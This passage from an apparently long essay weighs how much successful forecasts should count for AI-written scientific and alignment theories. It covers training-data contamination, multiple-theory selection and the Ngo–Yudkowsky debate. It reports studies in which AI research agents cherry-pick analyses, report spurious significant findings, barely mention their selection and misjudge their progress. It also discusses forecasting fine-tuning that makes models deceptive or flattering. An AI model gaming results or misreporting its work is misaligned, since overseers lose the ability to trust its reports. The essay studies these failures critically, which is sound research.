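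So psychologists probably did a good deal of harmful accommodation, but they mostly presented the results as if they had predicted them. An accommodationist can say that the fault lay in hiding how they had arrived at their hypotheses, and that readers could have made allowances if they had known. A predictivist can answer that readers would have needed to know about every comparison and every discarded analysis, and that a preregistered success is useful because it removes that need.

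The figures also concern single hypotheses, usually that one thing affects another, and evidence for such a hypothesis can be much weaker evidence for a theory that implies it. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.2 implies that sleep improves test scores. If the theory is false, there is still a 50% chance that sleep improves scores for another reason. If a preregistered study with the error rates above finds an improvement, the probability that the effect is real rises from 0.6 to 0.96, but the probability of the theory rises only from 0.2 to 0.32.

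A periodic table that covers 62 elements is also very different from a correlation picked out of a large data set. The more facts a theory has to fit at once, the less room there may be to adjust it for any one of them. The failure rate of hypotheses in psychology is therefore weak evidence of how much fitted facts should count in favour of a theory like Mendeleev's.

A predictivist can respond that theories imply many hypotheses, and that a series of preregistered successes would support a theory more than a single success does. If the theory about sleep made five predictions like the first and all five succeeded, its probability would rise to about 0.86. This assumes that if the theory is false, one success doesn't make the next more likely. That assumption would fail if a single rival theory made the same five predictions.

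## What counts as unused evidence when an AI writes the theory

Preregistration works because nobody can fit a hypothesis to data that don't exist yet. But new experiments take time, so anyone who receives a theory from an AI system will be tempted to check it first against existing results. That check is worth much less if the system used those results to write the theory.

Finding out what evidence a human theorist used is hard, and it is harder with an AI author. The likely authors are *language models*, which learn to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, and nobody can say what each part of that text contributed to a particular theory. A model may also forecast correctly only because a new case resembles many old ones, or because it wrote many theories and its readers see only the one that succeeded.

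### Exposure to the results

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers in an AI system's training data or in material it could look up. It mostly affects *backtests*, in which someone scores a theory or a forecaster against results published after the date when its information supposedly ends. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher gives a language model only papers from before 2024, asks it for a theory of why some training methods make AI systems deceptive, and compares the theory with experiments from 2024 and 2025. This takes an afternoon, rather than the two years needed to wait for new experiments. But if the model's training data run to the middle of 2025, they may already include most of the answers.

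A model can pick up experimental results without training on descriptions of the experiments themselves. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain that whatever settles a question also leaves traces in other texts. For example, a model asked to predict, as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession that year may have trained on later articles about factory closures there. Together, these articles reveal much of the answer even though none of them contains the question.

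Even a partial leak greatly improves a forecast's score. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast made without the leak would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. The score is 0.6², or 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09. According to Zhang and Stadie's formula, moving a fraction w of the way to the truth gives w(2 − w) of the benefit of knowing the answer. Moving halfway therefore gives 75% of the benefit, and moving 30% of the way gives 51%.

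A result supports a theory less if the AI model that wrote the theory may have already seen the result. Suppose a true theory would certainly imply the result, and a false one has a 10% chance of implying it by luck. If the model had not seen the result, a success has a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the model had seen it, in which case it would have written a theory that fits, true or not. A false theory then succeeds with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the ratio drops to 2.7. Even a 5% chance of exposure lowers the ratio from 10 to 6.9.

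Many language models can also search the web, and it is hard to keep recent information out of their search results. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and restricted Google to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated old pages without changing their dates. A 2016 article carried a list of related stories that included one about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 revealed the answer to one question because it mentioned no war.

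El Lahib and colleagues then tested a language model on 93 questions for which the search had turned up an answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the model had almost no skill on these questions without the leaks, and the leaks made it look like a good forecaster.

Exposure doesn't always have such a large effect. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search the web while they answer medical exam questions. In one older set of questions, web pages revealed nearly a quarter of the answers. But leaks raised the systems' overall scores by at most about 4%.

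Backtest questions can leak information about outcomes, just as pages can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write backtest questions know what happened next, which can influence what they ask. For instance, someone compiling questions about old alignment experiments will mostly find experiments that people thought worth publishing. If she asks whether some obscure change in training makes a model deceptive, a forecasting model that recognizes the backtest can infer that the answer is probably yes.

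### Checking for contamination

The usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. If it does much better on the earlier questions, people suspect contamination, meaning that the model trained on the answers. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have trained on them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions in this set. The likely reason is that a model's information about the world goes out of date, so it forecasts next month better than next year. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of data from a backtest alone can separate this effect from contamination.

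They offer two better checks. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff, which is a sign of contamination because genuine skill should decline gradually with time. The second compares the model with a similar one whose training data stop before any of the answers appeared. With these methods they found no significant contamination in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every backtest.

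Other researchers try to prevent leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences for one forecasting system: a date filter on searches, a second model that checks the results for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that post the answers. These defences all concern searching and don't remove anything from the training data.

Asking the AI to forecast experiments that nobody has run is much simpler. In principle, use-novelty still matters more than temporal novelty. But when an AI writes the theory, the date of a result is often the only evidence a judge can check that the AI didn't use it.

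### New cases of a familiar kind

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most correct outputs of trained models are closer to accommodations than to predictions, because a new result can still closely resemble results the model was trained on. They adapt definitions from White, who thought of a theorist as selecting a theory rather than moulding one. Training similarly selects one setting of a network's parameters from all those its design allows. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input. Otherwise, it is a prediction.

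To illustrate this, they trained a neural network to detect cancer that had spread, using up to 32,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from a Dutch hospital. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancerous image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.98 on slides kept out of training but taken from the same hospital, and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

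Pizzochero and Ratti don't count all the network's correct answers as predictions, even though it hadn't trained on any of these images. They think training selects for patterns, not for answers to individual images. A new image from the first hospital has the same patterns as the training images, including both the marks of cancer and the effects of that hospital's stain, so they call a correct answer about it a "pure accommodation". An image from the second hospital shares the marks of cancer but not the effects of the first hospital's stain, so a correct answer about it is partly an accommodation and partly a prediction.

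Their *prediction score* estimates how much of each it is. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, and images that it treats alike get similar lists. The score is the average distance between a new image's list and those of the most similar training images, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Using the ten most similar training images, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, so the network tended to make mistakes on images far from its training data. It was also less confident about such images, even when it was right.

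They found similarly low scores for ESM-2, a much larger model that fills in missing parts of proteins. They tested it on 300 proteins added to a database about five years after the model's training data ended, and the median score of its correct answers was 0.17. Proteins new to the database are often close relatives of older ones.

However, a network's scores can be low because it has learned something general, which is not a good reason to give it less credit. Pizzochero and Ratti call held-out images from the first hospital pure accommodations and images from the second mixed cases. The two groups have almost the same median scores, and Pizzochero and Ratti take this as a sign that the mixed cases are mostly accommodation. But a network that has learned to ignore the stain will also have low scores, because it will give similar lists to images with different stains.

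### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that trained models never make pure predictions. Their criterion rules out pure predictions in any experiment, whatever the images show. They count a correct output as an accommodation if the new input shares all its patterns with the training data, and attribute it to luck if the input shares none.

Under Pizzochero and Ratti's definition, a network's success on its training images and its success on new images from the same hospital would both count as accommodation, but only success on the new images is evidence against overfitting. Suppose one network has memorized its training images and guesses about all others, with a 50% chance of being right each time, while a second has learned a pattern and gets 95% of new images right. Both are perfect on the training images, so their success there favours neither.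 Ten correct answers in a row about new images from the same hospital favour the second network by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 600 to 1.

They are right about a different rival hypothesis, that the network has learned to recognize something about the first hospital's stain that happens to go with cancer. Such a network will do just as well on new images from that hospital as one that has learned to recognize cancer. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, however many of those images the network gets right, and only images from elsewhere can separate them. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that success on unfamiliar inputs is what should raise our confidence in a model, whether or not we call it prediction.

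So whether a familiar case is useful evidence depends on which rival explanation we want to rule out. A language model may have read about hundreds of experiments in which researchers changed how they trained a chatbot and measured the effect. If its theory correctly predicts the next such experiment, that is some evidence the theory isn't just a list of old results. But it is little evidence against a *local regularity*, a pattern that holds for the systems people have tested so far and fails for some others. Ruling that out requires a test on a different kind of system, like the test on the second hospital's images.

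### Theories and trained models

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that their criterion doesn't threaten ordinary science, even though general relativity's prediction that the sun bends starlight depends on facts about gravity that were already in Einstein's data. Einstein, they say, chose his theory partly on principles that didn't come from those data, including the equivalence principle, according to which gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Part of what the theory implies about starlight comes from these principles. A trained network has no such principles about its subject, so nearly everything it predicts about a new case comes from patterns in its training data.

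The contrast is a matter of degree, since the equivalence principle draws partly on the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. It is still useful for asking which of the two an AI-written theory more closely resembles.

What counts as unused evidence depends on where the theory's forecasts come from. The language model is a trained network, but the theory it writes is a set of sentences whose implications people can work out without consulting the model. Suppose the theory is that AI systems mislead their testers when training rewards answers that testers can't check. Anyone can infer that rewarding only checkable answers should make systems mislead less. If this holds for a new kind of system, it supports the theory much as the bending of starlight supported general relativity.

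But suppose the model also predicts that the rate will fall by 40%, a figure the theory doesn't imply. The model may have based it on the experiment's resemblance to dozens of published ones, just as the network assessed new tissue by its resemblance to old tissue. If the figure is correct, that is reason to trust the model's forecasts of similar experiments, but it hardly supports the theory.

A judge can tell these cases apart by giving the written theory to people who haven't seen the model's forecasts and asking them what it implies. (Another language model would be a poor substitute, since it may have trained on the same experiments.)

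Exposure is still a problem. Worrall gives a theory credit for known results that follow from its core, but a language model can choose the core to fit results it was exposed to, which in effect adjusts a hidden parameter.

### A thousand theories

A scientist may propose a few theories in her career, but a language model can write a thousand in a day. Suppose that 1,000 theories each make ten yes-or-no forecasts, and that all of them are guessing. A guesser has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of getting all ten right, or 1 in 1,024, so we should expect

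**1,000 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.98**

perfect records, or about one. There is a 62% chance of at least one. Anyone who sees only that theory will be impressed.

The expected number of perfect records also depends on how many forecasts there are and how easy they are:

| Guessing theories | Ten forecasts, each 50% likely to be right | Twenty forecasts, each 50% likely to be right | Ten forecasts, each 80% likely to be right |
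|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 107 |
| 1,000,000 | 977 | 0.95 | 107,000 |

Ten more forecasts compensate for considering a thousand times as many theories, provided the forecasts are hard to guess. Most changes in training may have no measurable effect, for example, so a guesser who always answers "no" could be right 80% of the time. Getting ten out of ten right would then be very weak evidence for a theory.

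Suppose a judge hears of only one theory, gives it a probability of 0.1, and then learns that its ten hard forecasts all came true. If a true theory would get them all right, and the likelihood ratio is 1,024, the probability rises to 99%. She then finds out that the theory was one of 1,000 rivals. At most one of them can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Unless this theory stood out from the others beforehand, she should have started at 0.001 or less, and the ten successes raise that to at most about 51%.

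Counting the theories can also overstate the problem, because theories from one model are often variations on each other. If the 1,000 theories fall into 50 groups and all the theories in a group make the same forecasts, the chance that at least one gets a perfect record by luck drops from 62% to about 5%. So the judge needs to see what the discarded theories forecast as well as how many there were. The model can also make new forecasts with the winning theory alone, like the researcher who searches through many correlations.

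### What AI research agents report

Some evidence on how often AI systems hide this kind of selection now comes from *AI research agents*, language models that run code and experiments and write up the results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from imaginary trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Four leading agents reported a statistically significant effect between 54% and 98% of the time.

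The agent with the highest rate found an effect in 97 of 99 datasets. Testing all nine outcomes, each measured twice, would produce a false positive only about 60% of the time if the 18 tests were independent, so the agent presumably also searched through groups of participants and ways of analysing them. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues took analyses the same agent had chosen and ran them on new datasets with no effect. The analyses found an effect only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The agent's findings would have failed on the new data without any selection, even though these data were of exactly the same kind as the old, which is another reason not to dismiss success on familiar cases.

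The request for a compelling finding encouraged this behaviour, but agents also select results when they have a more specific goal. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, describe the InnovationEval study, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned this. Once the researchers removed the selection that was not part of the task, little of the claimed improvement remained. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents' gains were two thirds smaller on a later year of data than on the year they had tuned on.

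Some misreporting looks more like carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 papers by AI agents passed an integrity check. That pass rate is uncertain, since a second automated judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30. They also traced a sample of the numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Agents also misjudge their own progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that when agents counted a result as an improvement, it beat their previous best only 16% of the time in one task and 29% in another.

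*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, examined all the code and logs from two research projects by agents and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up attractive initial claims when the data didn't support them, although 7 of 11 survey respondents had expected them to cherry-pick. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose whichever defensible result best fitted a hypothesis. This instruction barely changed the agents' estimates, but it reversed one agent's verdict on the hypothesis.

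Agents' behavior thus depends a good deal on the agent and its instructions, and a judge can't detect selection from the final report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas and the same data, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions. For 78% of the reports, a majority of human experts found no serious fault with the methods, and AI reviewers passed 86%. The judge needs a complete record of what the agent tried, kept by someone other than the agent.

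One advantage of an AI author over a human one is that people can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues reran their agent on random parts of the data. It chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the cases where that analysis looked at least as good as before, and in only 0.3% of the others. When they corrected the reported results for this preference, the rate of false positives fell from 98% to about 5%. However, the corrected test detected a real effect only about half the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

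The same technique could show whether an AI needed a particular result to write its theory, which we can only imagine for a human theorist. Researchers can remove the result from the model's files, or replace it with a different one, and ask for a theory again. If the model keeps writing the same theory, the theory didn't depend on the result being in the files. But if the result was in the training data, the model may still have used it, since rerunning the model doesn't remove what it learned in training.

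## How well AI-written theories and alignment forecasts have done

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, an AI system that has written 2,856 theories about AI research. Its developers checked many of the theories' predictions against later papers. When a user asks for a theory of some subject, such as how AI tutors affect learning, Theorizer finds up to 100 relevant papers and extracts their results. The language model GPT-4.1 then writes theories to account for those results. A theory usually consists of one or two laws, each with a statement of where it applies and the evidence for it.

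For comparison, Jansen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write theories without any papers. They asked for accurate laws in some cases and novel laws in others, which gave them four groups of about 800 to 1,200 laws each.

Theorizer could use papers up to June 2025, and the test used 4,554 papers from the next six months. GPT-4.1's training data reportedly end in June 2024, so contamination probably doesn't explain its successes. To score the laws, other language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, derived about five predictions from each one, wrote down what would count for and against each prediction, and then read the later papers. A prediction's *precision* is the number of papers that support it divided by the number that either support or contradict it.

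| What the laws aimed for | Source | Average precision | Laws that at least one paper tested | GPT-4.1's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 0.88 | 45% | 79% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 0.90 | 51% | 83% |
| Novelty | Memory | 0.34 | 4% | 67% |
| Novelty | Papers | 0.61 | 16% | 76% |

### Safe laws and risky laws

The table seems to measure Popper's trade-off between being right and saying something new. Results in later papers nearly always agreed with GPT-4.1's theories when the goal was accuracy, but much less often when the goal was novelty. In most of the novelty-focused cases, nobody had run a relevant experiment.

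The success of the safe laws is less impressive than it looks, because many of the results may have been easy to predict without them. Suppose researchers without the laws would have given the result of a typical safe prediction a probability of 0.85, and the result of a typical risky one 0.2. If a law entails the result, a safe success multiplies the odds on the law by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and a risky success multiplies them by 5, so about ten safe successes would equal one risky one. Jansen and colleagues didn't measure how often people would have made the same predictions without the laws, so we can't tell how much of an achievement a precision of 0.90 is.

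The comparison is also an imperfect test of Popper's idea. For the novel laws, the researchers raised a setting that makes GPT-4.1's word choice more random, which may have caused some of the failures. The figure of 0.34 is based on only 34 laws, with an average of 1.4 relevant papers each.

Reading papers raised the precision of the novel laws from 0.34 to 0.61, although a language model rated the two groups about equally novel (6.3 and 6.1 out of 10). This suggests that a theorist who knows more can take similar risks and fail less often. But later papers tested the laws based on reading four times as often as the others, so those laws may have been closer to what researchers were already studying, and therefore less risky than the ratings suggest.

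GPT-4.1's own confidence was a poor guide to which kind of law to trust. Between the accurate and the novel laws that it wrote from memory, its confidence fell by 12 percentage points while precision fell by 54. It was slightly too modest about the safe laws and far too sure of the risky ones. (Jansen and colleagues note that novel predictions may look worse than they are, since few papers test them.)

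The number of theories also overstates how many different ideas the system produced. Jansen and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4.1 for theories of the same subject. When it worked from memory, it soon produced only duplicates. Duplicates were less common when it could read papers.

### Machines as judges

In this study, language models wrote the theories, worked out what they implied and judged whether the evidence matched. An example that Jansen and colleagues print in full shows how this can go wrong. One law holds that AI tutoring systems engage students more when they include several simulated characters, such as classmates and assistants. The scoring models examined 14 papers and gave the law a perfect precision of 1.0.

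That score came from a single paper, which supposedly confirmed two predictions. In its experiment, students reached a higher cognitive level as the number of simulated companions rose to four. The benefit then levelled off, and shrank above six. The judge took the rise as support for the prediction that a greater variety of characters increases engagement or social presence. But the passage it quoted is about the number of characters and cognitive level, not variety or engagement. The judge took the decline as support for the second prediction, that too many characters make learning less efficient.

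A theory that companions help until there are too many, with no number specified, would have fitted a peak at three or at thirty. It does rule out a flat line, so it is more testable than Adler's psychology, but only slightly.

Published papers are also a biased sample of experiments, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Suppose that 75% of relevant experiments support a set of laws, and that researchers publish every supporting result but only a third of the contrary ones. The measured precision would then be 75/(75 + 8.3), or 0.90. A backtest on published papers can't distinguish this inflated figure from a true success rate of 90%.

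### Forecasting misalignment before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiments, so publication bias doesn't affect their results. They studied *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. If the examples have a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the customer, the model sometimes misbehaves in unrelated ways. Developers usually discover this only by testing the model afterwards.

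Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions. For each one, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular type of failure, such as deception, more common. To find the answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on datasets from a collection of 32. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, each with exactly one misaligned option. The answer to a forecasting question was "yes" only if the model chose misaligned options significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning normally produces.

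Chen and colleagues set aside the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for the final test, so every question in it combined a new model with new data. The answer was "yes" for 95 of the 426 questions, or 22%.

This base rate makes plain accuracy misleading, since someone who always says "no" is right 78% of the time but catches none of the failures. The best forecaster in the study was right only 70% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. If it was equally good at recognizing both, then on the original 426 questions it would correctly warn of about 66 of the 95 failures and give about 100 false alarms. Its overall accuracy would be below 78%, and only 40% of its warnings would be correct.

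Chen and colleagues therefore also report the AUC (which they call AUROC), which here measures how well a forecaster ranks the "yes" cases above the "no" cases. They asked 17 leading language models for forecasts without any special training. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of 0.653, and the worst did slightly worse than guessing. When the models under test forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning, their AUC was 0.448.

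The best forecaster was a composite of a language model and a simple formula. An AI agent reads the training data and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model, and a language model scores how strongly the data push towards each type of failure. The formula then combines four numbers:

- the score for the failure in question
- the highest score for any failure
- how often this failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
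- how often the model already chose the misaligned options before fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues set the formula's weights using 2,336 results from weaker models. The table compares the composite with alternatives, including Inkling, an open model they trained to forecast. A lower Brier score is better. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
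| Composite | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Inkling, trained on past answers | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, without this training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Always answering 22% | 0.5 | 0.173 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the composite did, but its probabilities were so far off that always forecasting 22% would have earned a better Brier score. A good ranking isn't enough for a judge who wants to multiply likelihood ratios, because that requires accurate probabilities.

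The study's five held-out models were stronger than the ones used to set the formula but weaker than the leading models that made forecasts. Its multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the composite's signals to remove suspicious examples from training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

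### Forecasting skill without a theory

The composite forecaster performs well on a task that matters for alignment, but it doesn't include a theory of why training goes wrong. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that someone could predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to past training runs, without understanding what drives the property. In their view, the ability to predict is necessary for a scientific theory of training but not sufficient.

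They contrast this kind of curve-fitting with a prediction Darwin made in 1862. After seeing an orchid with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, he concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin's reasoning also applies to other flowers and insects, whereas the composite's formula gives no reason to expect it to work for other kinds of training. Chen and colleagues tested the formula only on fine-tuning with about 1,000 examples at a time.

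One of the formula's four numbers does come from a theory. Earlier researchers had suggested that narrow bad training makes a model adopt a generally bad character. If so, the strongest push towards *any* failure should help predict all the other failures, and the formula relies almost entirely on that number. This gives the theory some support, since the test used new models and new data. But a much less interesting theory, that worse data do more damage, implies nearly the same thing.

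The results for Inkling also suggest that a model can forecast well without explaining its forecasts well. When Chen and colleagues trained one version on the reasoning behind its own better forecasts, its AUC did not rise, but a version trained only on the answers improved a good deal. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning was poor even when the forecast was good.

### Predicting how values spread

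In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict how teaching a model one value changes its other values. They cite a surprising finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The researchers took 66 values from the document in which the company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They then trained models separately on each of 49 of these values, using four base models and two training methods. They gave each trained model situations in which two values conflicted, and recorded how far its choices had shifted towards or away from each of the 66.

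They compared several ways of predicting these shifts from how similar two values are. One method compares the values' written descriptions. Another uses *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. For each value, it measures how activations differ between responses that express the value and responses that oppose it. If two values produce similar differences, training on one should also strengthen the other.

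Liu and colleagues scored each method by its rank correlation with the measured shifts, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, while the descriptions reached only 0.05. No similarity-based method could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while teaching value A may affect B more than the reverse. If the figures follow bell curves, someone picking the larger of two shifts would be right about 65% of the time using activations and 52% using descriptions.

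The activations were use-novel evidence in a fairly strict sense, because Liu and colleagues computed them without using any results from the trained models. They compared five methods and highlighted the best, but that selection is unlikely to explain a gap this large across eight combinations of model and training method.

This is discouraging for theories of alignment that rely on the meanings of words such as "honesty" and "kindness". But the method based on descriptions only measured how similar two texts are. A theorist who reasoned about the values might do better, but the study didn't test that.

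### Methods that AI researchers found

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model with each one, and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks without reducing its general capabilities.

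Several of the precautions resemble those that philosophers and statisticians recommend:

- Before training, an agent had to describe its method and the reasons for it in a short paper. The system then froze the paper, so the agent couldn't change its reasons to fit the result.
- The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions.
- One benchmark for each failure was hidden from the agents altogether.
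- A separate test, called Petri, simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Nobody used its results to choose between the methods in the main experiment.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then picked the leading method that did best on that benchmark for further tests. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it reduced misbehaviour in almost all the Petri tests. They rightly treat Petri as the stricter test, because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose the method.

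When the agents worked to improve their scores on only one benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalize. A method that raises one score may rely on a quirk of how that benchmark measures deception, and such a quirk is less likely to help on several different benchmarks at once.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score for deception and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they couldn't test and revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of about 5 percentage points, the best would look about 13 points better than it was. That alone wouldn't explain the 65-point difference, but the agents' chance to learn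 from failed attempts might explain much of the rest.

Requiring novelty did less harm here than it did for Theorizer. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the novelty score of the winning method for flattery rose from 39 to 64, and they report that novel methods sometimes performed better. The agents could try a risky idea and drop it within hours if it failed, whereas Theorizer had to produce its laws without running experiments.

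The successes support the claim that these methods reduce these failures in models of roughly this kind. They give much less support to the agents' explanations of why the methods work, because an agent can find a good method by trial and error and be wrong about why it works. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about training procedures found by searching through enough alternatives. An agent's explanation would have faced a harder test if the agent had also had to predict which changes to the method would make it stop working.

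### Ngo and Yudkowsky on advance predictions

Human theorists of alignment have not always tested their theories in this way either, and some dispute how much such testing matters. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long written conversation in late 2021. Yudkowsky had for years predicted that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity. Ngo, another writer on AI risk, was less pessimistic. Part of Yudkowsky's case rested on *expected utility theory*, which describes an agent as weighing each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. He expected very capable AI systems to work roughly like this.

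Ngo asked which successful predictions supported expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many, because people had usually noticed the theory's consequences long before anyone stated it. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people enjoy sex. Evolutionary psychology explains why creatures didn't evolve to enjoy rolling down hills instead, as they could have, even if a critic dismisses the implication as common sense. Similarly, he said, expected utility theory implies that people want some things more than others and act on what they think is likely.

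Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is important evidence. But he thought a theory deep enough to support such strong claims about the future should also have led to some surprising discoveries, as the theory of evolution has. He added that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

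Yudkowsky answered that there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and both were already familiar. Anyone who refused to reason from them, he argued, would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He said he would have loved to have detailed advance predictions, but since he didn't, he lowered his confidence and carried on.

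Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory, as Howson and Worrall also argued, but his examples don't help much in this dispute. People want some things more than others, which is strong evidence against the idea that creatures want things at random. Ngo didn't hold that idea, though. He suspected that the theory applies to real minds only in a messy way, which might leave room for very capable AI systems that are less dangerous than Yudkowsky feared. People would want some things more than others on that view too, so the likelihood ratio between the two positions is close to 1.

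They also disagreed about who can be trusted to work out what a theory implies. When Ngo said that any theory can be made to fit the past, Yudkowsky objected that this happens only when someone derives its consequences incorrectly. Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly was the question in dispute. This is Lipton's worry about fudging, and it applies equally to an AI system that explains known results with its own theory.

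In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI systems would be able to do before they reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and said that his theory didn't imply he should be able to. But he counted the abilities of the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of them.

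Yudkowsky made at least one bold forecast in the earlier conversation, that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Passengers in several cities can now pay for rides in driverless cars, so on an ordinary reading the forecast was wrong. This is a reason to trust his sense of timing less, but it is little evidence about expected utility theory, which doesn't predict when self-driving cars will be commercialized.

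## How far successful forecasts should raise trust in an AI's alignment theory

An AI system could build up a record of advance forecasts much faster than Ngo or Yudkowsky could. Suppose one writes the theory that AI systems mislead their testers when training rewards answers that testers can't check, and that its first ten forecasts about new training experiments all come true. Its readers want to know how far to trust the theory, especially about systems more capable than any they have tested. There are three possibilities:

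- **General:** the theory is true of present systems and of stronger ones. Its prior probability is 0.1.
- **Local:** the theory describes a local regularity, which holds for present systems but fails for some stronger ones. Its prior is 0.3.
- **Guess:** the theory is wrong even about present systems, and its forecasts come true only by luck. Its prior is 0.6.

Suppose that a forecast about a present system has a 0.9 chance of coming true under General or Local, and a 0.5 chance under Guess. After ten correct forecasts, we multiply each prior by the probability of that record:

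- General: 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349
- Local: 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.1046
- Guess: 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

Dividing each number by their total, 0.1401, gives the row for ten forecasts below.

| Correct forecasts | General | Local | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.409 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.232 | 0.695 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.249 | 0.747 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.00001 |

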